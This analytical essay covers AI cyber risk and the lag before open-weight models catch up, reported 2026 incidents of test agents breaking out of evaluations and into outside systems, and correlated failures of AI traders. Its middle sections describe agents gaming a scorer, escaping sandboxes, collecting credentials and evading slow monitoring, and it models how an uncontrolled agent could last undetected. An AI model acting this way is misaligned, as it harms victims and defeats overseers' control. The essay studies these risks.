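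Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because soil contains traces of it. Toner concludes that trying to keep a dangerous capability scarce forever would be ineffective and oppressive. The alternative is to use the adaptation buffer to prepare defences against what attackers will soon be able to do.

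There are two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay wide availability, for example by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner, perhaps before any model has the capability. Only the first postpones the date on which attackers get it. That date is roughly:

date of wide availability = date a leading model first has the capability + time until an open-weight model matches it

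*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the two models performed about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack skills. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights in November, so the buffer for that level of ability lasted about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, so the buffer for that level hasn't ended.

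### From availability to harm

Harm can come before the buffer ends. The 2025 espionage group used a commercial model, lying to it about the purpose of the work, instead of waiting for an open-weight one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists other ways safeguards fail, such as developers releasing models without them or thieves stealing a model. Safeguards on closed models therefore reduce the number of attacks but can't guarantee that none will happen before a given date.

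Once the buffer ends, the developer can no longer step in. Anthropic could ban the group's accounts because the agent ran on its service, but nobody can cut off a group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. The model may not refuse much either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given.

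A simple model combines these effects. Let A be the number of attacks that capable groups would attempt each year, g the fraction that get past safeguards, and v the fraction of those that succeed:

successful attacks per year before the open-weight match = A × g × v
successful attacks per year after it = A × v

Defences lower v. The table uses invented values to show how long it takes, after a leading model gains the capability, for the chance that at least one attack has succeeded to reach 50%. In the top row, groups attempt 20 attacks a year, safeguards stop 90% of them, 10% of the rest succeed, and an open-weight model gains the same capability six months after the leading model.

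| Case | Successful attacks a year before the match | Successful attacks a year after the match | Months until an even chance of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Open-weight model catches up in three months | 0.2 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Safeguards stop only half of attacks | 1 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Defences halve the success rate after the match | 0.2 | 1 | 13.1 |
| Half as many attempted attacks | 0.1 | 1 | 13.7 |

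With these values, weak safeguards bring the first attack forward about as much as shortening the lag by three months would. The model doesn't include the number of law-abiding firms using agents. That number could matter only through v, if the victims' own tools make attacks easier, as they may have at Binance.

The estimate also depends on more than the date of the first attack. Binance had about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets frozen by early November, some 45% of the total. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures remedies because they reduce the damage after an attack has succeeded.

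### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary by a factor of two. In October 2026, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index of cybersecurity ability from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general benchmarks and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

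Most of the difference probably comes from the skill being measured. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's general index and found an average lag of four months from January to May, which is shorter than the lag on Epoch AI's cyber index. A general average also conceals longer lags in some skills other than hacking. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

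The estimated gap also depends on the choice of model and date. Lee and Barry published their estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. On any such measure, the gap widens until the next strong open-weight model is released and then shrinks abruptly, so two estimates made seven weeks apart can differ even if the trend hasn't changed.

The cyber lag is the right figure for estimating when open-weight models could enable new cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar range of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and AISI's later test of Kimi suggests that the gap has broadly held since. If a closed model gained a new hacking ability at the start of December 2026, open-weight models would gain it in June or early July 2027 by Lee and Barry's lag. Raschka's lag gives early March, which would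 be too early if the cyber lag persists.

These lags compare released models, so they measure the buffer imperfectly. A laboratory may have a capability for months before releasing it, and people who know about it can start preparing before the release. But Toner, like Goemans and colleagues, warns that new techniques can improve models that are already public, so the buffer could end without any new release.

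### When defenders' use of AI delays harm

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they often get the best ones first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, then its most capable model for cybersecurity, to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Some people argue that the newest models can always defend against attacks by older ones, but Toner accepts this only in some cases.

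Finding a weakness is faster than fixing it everywhere. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, favour giving defenders a head start, but observe that AI has so far sped up discovery more than repair. Developers have to test each fix, and the organisations that install it have to test it again while keeping their systems running. This caution is reasonable, because a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. But delay is also risky. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could exploit the interval between a fix becoming public and users receiving it.

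A head start therefore delays harm only where defenders fix their systems before attackers get a similar model. Suppose attackers get one six months after defenders do. A cloud provider that takes one month to repair its systems finishes five months early. A hospital that takes a year is exposed for six months, however good the model that found the weakness. Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which spend too little on security and have relied on human attackers being too scarce to target them. If AI makes attacks cheap, they lose that protection. Attackers can choose their targets, so the slowest defenders largely determine when the first serious harm occurs, much as the most hazardous deployers determine when the first accident occurs.

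Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, sees little point in arguing about restricted access when freely available models are catching up. This underrates a delay of several months, in which a well-run company can fix a lot of software. The argument is stronger against relying on restriction for years.

The evidence on how well defenders are using the time is mixed. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical weaknesses that people began calling the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing the internet's software. But responders would also be overstretched if there were too few of them, and the number of disclosures doesn't show how many organisations have installed the fixes.

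Better software repair might not have protected Binance, because the attackers got in by deceiving its employees. The exchange plans to invest more in AI-enabled detection, which might catch a similar intrusion sooner. But a detection tool usually needs broad access to the systems it monitors, and Ee and Kraprayoon caution that defenders can introduce new vulnerabilities when they adopt AI tools. Whether such a tool delays the next theft will depend partly on what an attacker could do after taking it over.

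## OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems: uncontrolled agents

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website hosts a large collection of AI models and datasets. People were behind the Binance theft, but no one told these agents to break in, and OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face had announced it. The agents were therefore uncontrolled in the full sense.

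### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. Each of the test's 898 tasks asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have and intended the agents to have no internet access, but they reached the internet anyway. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online, and from 11 to 13 July agents spread through Hugging Face's systems, running code on dozens of servers and obtaining some private data.

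Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It linked them to the intrusion on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

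OpenAI had missed earlier chances. One of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. In early July the agents overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, but the people managing the repair didn't realise that agents had been communicating with one another.

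The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said they had been looking for the test's solutions. The outside investigators concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept flags they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its flag, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the attack. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

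### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700 to reporters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

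Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their later break-in to part of OpenAI's own research network. The study's scope also excluded how OpenAI had detected and handled the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

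The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and METR cannot rule out that the agents deliberately misled them. The count of 1,200 is fairly reliable because a simple text search found 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board. The explanation of why the agents under investigation acted as they did is less reliable because it depends more on AI summaries.

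### OpenAI as the permissive deployer

OpenAI both developed the models and deployed the agents. About 95% of the attacking agents ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no customers had adopted the model that did most of the damage. The other 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

This was a very permissive deployment by the standards of ordinary firms, few of which launch tens of thousands of agents, tell them to attack software and let some of them reason for far longer than was available to any paying customer. Among leading developers, however, it was unremarkable. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, calls the testing "totally normal" and says the difference was how capable the models had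 become. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks OpenAI neither isolated nor monitored the agents well. Both can be right if the industry's normal practice had become too loose for its newest models.

OpenAI was one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world, so permissive deployers can include large firms as well as careless start-ups. The case also raises doubts about the argument that firms limit risk by trying agents in less critical settings first, because the harm came from a test.

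In July 2026, probably only a handful of developers could have caused such an event, so in the first-event model, a million more firms using agents for invoices would have added almost nothing to the risk. Adoption contributes indirectly, because customers' money helps pay for research models and OpenAI runs such tests partly to decide which safeguards its products need. But this link is too loose to help much in predicting when such an event would happen.

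### Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it had not meant to give them internet access. The test environment belonged to Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

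The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued the attack, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, but concluded again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic notes that this fits a pattern of newer models behaving better, but the scenarios differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

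On 5 August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose a case of its own (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into an unnamed organisation during a security test. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misconfiguration by the contractor Irregular, and asks how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during testing. Irregular said it was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. The Anthropic and Meta cases both came through Irregular, so they are poor evidence of how often developers independently make this mistake.

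In another test, the deployer was the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body whose job is to make AI safer. It intentionally gave Mythos 5 live internet access, again with reduced safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which distinguishes this case from the July ones. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then targeted real people and organisations. Among other things, they tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

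OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI deliberately reduced safeguards in their tests. Checking a network connection could have prevented Anthropic's and Meta's incidents. It would not have been enough for OpenAI, whose agents got past its restrictions, or for AISI, which wanted its agents online.

Anthropic's search also gives the total number of runs, which is rarely available. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a tester making 1,000 runs would have a 2% chance of an incident, and a developer making a million would expect about 21. But the rate shouldn't be applied elsewhere, because all three incidents came from one faulty set-up. Runs in that set-up were much more dangerous than average, and most others were probably much safer.

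### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

The term "rogue AI" covers several kinds of events that differ greatly in seriousness. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking into someone else's system from breaking out of the environment meant to contain the agent. Both have happened, but Sourbut treats full escape and the infiltration of an organisation by an AI insider as still hypothetical.

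OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's and Meta's agents also broke into systems, but they didn't have to break out first because they already had a way out. None of the agents escaped fully, which would mean running somewhere their developer couldn't switch them off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the model's parameters stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. When OpenAI finally understood what was happening, it could stop the test runs and lock the research model away.

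Insider infiltration looks less remote. By 19 July agents had administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's own research network, which is the kind of access an infiltrator would want. They had been there for days at most, and there is no sign that they were trying to establish a lasting presence.

### Warning shot or excess of zeal

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions nobody directed. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, also calls it that in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), and concludes that the world should stop making models smarter.

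Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejects the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Scientific American, adding that the agent did it by cheating. Oli Buckley takes a similar view in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*. John Thickstun of Cornell sees a commercial reason for caution, because OpenAI needs to raise money and investors hear stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones.

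Thickstun's suspicion is less convincing because Hugging Face detected the attack independently, and OpenAI's account includes weeks of missed warnings, which make the company look bad.

Woodward is right that the agents seem to have wanted only a passing score. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes no known case up to June, outside artificial scenarios, of agents taking egregious steps to gain long-term power, and the attack on Hugging Face isn't clearly one. But "it did it" is too generous. The instructions told agents to use only a specified flaw in the target program, and some agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. Some also stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access for the group. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, seems closest to the evidence. He calls the behaviour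 rogue because it went so far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he doesn't imply that the model had malicious goals.

On either reading, one deployer is enough for a first incident, but the choice between the readings matters more for what comes next. If agents are mainly chasing a score, removing impossible tasks and limiting how long agents work on them should reduce the problem a good deal. An agent that had staying free as a goal in itself would be a harder problem, and it would also have a reason to look for the resources that OpenAI's agents never needed.

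### What an uncontrolled agent would need to last

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them highly robust. OpenAI's agents lasted as long as they did because OpenAI was paying for their computers and hadn't noticed what they were doing. To survive after being noticed, an agent would need to find computing power and money elsewhere, along with outside systems too poorly defended to keep it out.

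Poorly defended systems are already plentiful. Claude needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and a company can have weak passwords without using agents. Wider adoption of agents adds openings, such as the forgotten token PocketOS left in a file, but an agent that can already choose among thousands of weak targets gains little from a few more.

Computing power looks scarcer. OpenAI's agents took over accounts on outside services and used one to relay traffic and another to store data, which takes far less computing power than running a leading model on stolen hardware. Such models need expensive chips, and whoever pays for the chips has a reason to investigate unexplained use. Wider adoption would mean that firms that don't monitor their hardware closely run more of these chips. The spread of open-weight models probably matters more, because an agent built on one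 wouldn't need to steal its own parameters. That spread depends on what developers release rather than on how many firms use agents.

There is little evidence on how much a lack of money limits uncontrolled agents. During one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found a free service it could use instead. This is only one episode and the sum was small, but it shows that a lack of money can hinder an agent without always stopping it. As more companies give agents payment accounts, there will be more money for an uncontrolled agent to steal or earn, and more sellers will be used to dealing with software.

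A single deployer could also supply all of this without theft. Somebody might set an agent running on rented servers, connect it to a well-funded account and forget about it, or lose the password needed to stop it. That account would limit the agent's size until the agent found other income, so one negligent person could probably cause a small, persistent problem but not a large one.

Adoption may matter most for detection. Hugging Face caught the July intrusion with the help of AI, and Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that an openly available Chinese model contributed to the defence. If more organisations used AI in this way, uncontrolled agents would have fewer places to go unnoticed. But the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI had better models than almost anyone,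 yet it took nine days from the start of the main attack to connect it with its own agents, which suggests that having good AI doesn't help much unless someone uses it to monitor the right systems.

An uncontrolled agent is also harder to find among many ordinary ones. Anthropic admits that its internal use of autonomous agents had grown to a scale that traditional monitoring wasn't built for, and a cloud company with many customers could face the same difficulty. Suppose one uncontrolled agent rents servers from a cloud company that also hosts legitimate agents. Each week, an automatic check has a 90% chance of flagging it but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate agents, and staff have time to investigate 50 of the flagged agents, chosen at random. The table uses these invented numbers to show how long the uncontrolled agent survives on average, treating each week as independent.

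| Situation | False alarms a week | Chance of catching the agent each week | Mean time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 legitimate agents | 10 | 90% | 1.1 weeks |
| 1 million legitimate agents | 1,000 | 4.5% | 22 weeks |
| 1 million, and staff can investigate 500 | 1,000 | 45% | 2.2 weeks |
| 1 million, and the check wrongly flags only 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 1.1 weeks |

If legitimate use rises a hundredfold, the uncontrolled agent has about five months before it is detected, instead of one week. A company with a hundred times the customers could afford more investigators or a better check, and either would remove most of the added delay. So adoption makes detection harder only where spending on security doesn't keep up. Anthropic's account of 2026 suggests that this spending can fall behind, at least for a while, even at a company that takes the risk seriously.

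On balance, broad adoption probably makes it somewhat easier for an uncontrolled agent to last, mostly by helping it blend in. The argument for this is weaker than the argument that one deployer can cause a first occurrence, which has already happened. No agent is known to have lasted after its developer tried to stop it, so there is no case to test the argument against.

### Where a warning could come from

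A survey of how many firms use agents would not have helped anyone foresee the July attack, because the main model had no customers and OpenAI would have counted as one company among thousands. Government checks tied to a product's release can also miss such risks. In June, US President Donald Trump signed an order setting up a framework to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, but OpenAI never planned to release this model.

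Capability tests did better. In May, METR found that small unauthorised deployments were already plausible and warned that more robust ones would become more plausible within months. The Hugging Face attack followed in July. This is only one success, and the warning gave no specific date. The tests are also hazardous, because the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all happened during attempts to measure hacking ability. Anthropic observes that such tests reward persistence and run many thousands of times.

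The most useful figures would cover how many agents developers run internally, for how long, and with what safeguards and monitoring. METR collected some of this information from four companies and tentatively plans to do so again in late 2026. Participation was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says that no existing regulation is designed to measure this risk. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a year with few incidents is due to safer agents or fewer dangerous tests.

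Disclosed incidents help to estimate how often agents get out of control, but their dates need careful interpretation. The run of announcements in July and August came partly from companies searching their records after OpenAI's statement. More followed in September, when OpenAI reported that agents had accessed Australian and US government databases in earlier months, as Higgins (2026) describes in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what the models can do. Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in April but came to light only in late July, so the first uncontrolled agent may well have acted before any date yet published.

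## AI traders in simulated markets: correlated failure

The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so one company could stop them. A correlated failure is harder to stop because the agents belong to many deployers, who chose them separately and may not know that their agents share a weakness.

Financial markets are a good place to look for correlated failures because traders respond to the same news within seconds and prices show how far wrong they have gone. But the evidence on AI agents comes mostly from simulations, which are better at showing how a correlated failure would work than how likely one is.

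### A market of AI traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated trading in a single asset over 100 rounds. The AI traders saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the asset's true value, then decided how much to buy or sell. "Noise traders" placed random orders, and a market maker quoted the prices at which everyone traded. After each round, the price moved in proportion to purchases minus sales, divided by the number of traders. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. Ross and colleagues measured how closely the price followed this value.

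The AI traders in each market were copies of a single model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. When the information was accurate, the average gap between the price and the true value shrank steadily as AI traders replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the gap was 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. The AI traders all reacted in much the same way, but because the information was accurate, their agreement moved the price toward the true value faster.

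A second experiment added misinformation. In every round, every AI trader received eight pieces of commentary claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120, a trader that believed the commentary would have put it at 92 to 96 and sold at a price of 100. The damage grew with the AI traders' share of the market. With AI traders alone, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders, and only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was mixed and neutral.

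The second result depends heavily on the experiment's design. The commentary contained trading instructions, and nobody in the market had a reason to doubt it. In a real market, some investors would have their own information and could profit by betting against a false rumour. Still, the experiment shows that these models will follow bad commentary even when they have a better estimate. It also shows that the same rise in AI trading can make a market more or less accurate, depending on whether the shared information is right.

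### Capable models from different companies

Firms might hope to avoid shared mistakes by buying models from different suppliers. Ross and colleagues tested whether different models err alike by giving seven of them 64 trading scenarios, which varied the asset's mispricing, recent trend and volatility, as well as analysts' opinions. For each model, they fitted a line that predicted its trades from the mispricing. They then calculated how strongly the remainders, the parts of the trades that mispricing didn't explain, were correlated between each pair of models. A correlation of 1 means that two models deviate in perfect step, and 0 means that their deviations are unrelated.

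Pairs of more capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to trading, had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether both models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. According to Ross and colleagues, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. If that holds generally, two competing banks could use models from different companies and still make the same bad trade at the same time.

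The sample is too small to be conclusive. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent and the statistical tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. The paper lists eight models for its experiments, two from each of four companies, so a panel of seven has only three same-company pairs. Most of the models were small and cheap, so the trend may not continue among the strongest ones.

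A much larger comparison supports the finding about capability but not the one about companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models to another. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for shared companies. But models from the same company also agreed more, by roughly two to seven percentage points, so switching supplier probably helps a little.

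Ross and colleagues suggest two reasons why capable models might converge. Models trained on overlapping data may learn to detect the same things, or preference training, which steers models towards answers people prefer, may push them towards similar responses. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second. In tests of open-weight models saved before and after preference training, the correlation between the errors of copies of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Because these were copies of the same model, the result explains less about why different companies' models agree.

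### Why uptake matters

Suppose N firms each hand a certain kind of decision to an agent. In a given year each firm's agent fails with probability p, and the correlation between any two firms' failures is r. The number of failures at one firm is 0 or 1 and has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of N such terms plus a covariance of r × p(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of firms:

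variance of the number failing = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

If p = 1%, 100 firms will have an average of one failure a year. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year departs from the average, is about 1 if failures are independent and about 3.3 if r = 0.1. With 10,000 firms, the average is 100 failures a year, and the standard deviation is about 10 if failures are independent and about 315 if r = 0.1.

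If failures are independent, the fraction of firms that fail therefore becomes more predictable as more firms join, because one firm's bad luck tends to cancel another's good luck. A shared error doesn't cancel because it pushes every firm the same way. Dividing the formula by N² gives the variance of this fraction, which approaches r × p(1 − p) as N grows and never falls below it. Ross and colleagues call this limit a risk floor. In their panel, the variance of the remainders was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, about half as much.

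A standard deviation gives little information about how bad a bad year is. For example, a shared flaw that takes effect once a century on average can produce r = 0.1. With 10,000 firms, about 68 (0.7%) would fail in an ordinary year and more than 3,200 (about 32%) in the bad one. Someone who watched for a decade would have a 90% chance of seeing only ordinary years and so concluding that the agents were safer than they are.

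Every row of the table assumes an economy of 10,000 firms, and only the number using correlated agents changes. The remaining firms fail independently at the same rate of 1% a year.

| Firms using correlated agents | Average failures a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 33 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 158 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 315 |

The average number of failures never changes, because the agents are no worse than whatever they replaced. The first 100 adopters barely change the spread, whereas in the first-event model a small minority of firms could determine when the first accident happened. Correlated failure is therefore a broad-adoption risk if all firms are the same size and the harm is simply the number of failures, but markets can violate both assumptions.

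### How much independence is left

By the same algebra, N agents whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent agents, a figure that can't exceed 1/r however many agents there are. Begin and colleagues tested this in a prediction market where ten copies of the model Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 5, 20 or 40 copies barely changed that figure. The ten-copy market was no more accurate than a single copy; the market was right 67.6% of the time and the single copy 70.2%.

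Mixing models helped somewhat. Across four families of models of similar size, the correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 without mixing. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which Begin and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the correlations.

AI models' forecasts of real events look even more alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At those correlations, the three models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people would be worth 1.9 to 2.5.

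The contrast is probably exaggerated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if the forecasters are excellent and share no bias. The figures for people come from earlier research, which may measure error differently.

In hiring, shared errors could leave the same applicants rejected by every firm. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to rank real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected if only five or six firms had ranked them independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the simulation doesn't show that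 a fifth of all applicants were wrongly rejected.

Correlation also had benefits in a second version that Kim and colleagues ran, in which each firm could hire one person and each person could accept one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did best with the newest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their similarity. Firms therefore have a reason to choose similar models even if the economy would be safer with more variety. Ross and colleagues also describe this collective-action problem.

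Choosing dissimilar models has modest benefits. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models from 20 providers and found little diversity to exploit. When they answered by majority vote, groups of five models chosen for their differences got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. The study used exam-style questions, and Tieman and Markou have not yet tested agents that use tools.

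### From simulated traders to real firms

Ross and colleagues varied the share of AI traders in their market but not the total number of traders, and they say that how the results scale with population size is important and still needs testing. The claim that correlation becomes more dangerous as more firms join therefore rests on algebra and on correlations measured between models. The algebra is sound, but the correlation r among real firms remains uncertain.

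Real firms add their own data, instructions and limits, which should lower the correlation between their models' errors. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. A bank's private information about its customers might lower it more than a change of role does. But banks also buy the same news feeds and use similar risk models, which would raise it again.

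Models can share an error without causing a correlated failure if the people consulting them don't act on it. This human check is absent when an agent trades without approval. Spiro looked at 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and did not detect a shift in human forecasts towards the models' views. The result is weak evidence about ordinary investors, because the forecasters were unusually skilled and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

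People's behaviour is correlated too, so r is not zero among them either. The history of financial panics seems inconsistent with the claim by Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional. The relevant quantity is how much agents add to the existing correlation. They might add very little if they replaced nervous investors who all read the same headlines.

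A more elaborate simulation suggests that shared models aren't the main danger in a market crash. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) modelled AI agents that manage people's savings, using 33 years of real share returns. The agents formed opinions about shares, but many also followed automatic safety rules, such as selling when prices became volatile. Kohli measured how far the agents themselves pushed down the share index over five days. The fall exceeded only 1% of the time was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%.

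These losses did not rise when more of the agents used the same model. The agents' opinions mostly led them to move money between shares, whereas the safety rules made many of them reduce their total shareholdings at the same time. Varying the rules' settings, staggering sales and limiting how much agents could trade together cut the losses by 63%. Spreading the agents across more providers had almost no effect.

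Concentration did matter when one provider's model went wrong. Kohli gave one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by as much as 1.05% when that provider served about 80% of agents, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. Using several providers therefore helps protect against a flaw in one of them, but not against a false story that reaches all of them or a selling rule that all their customers use.

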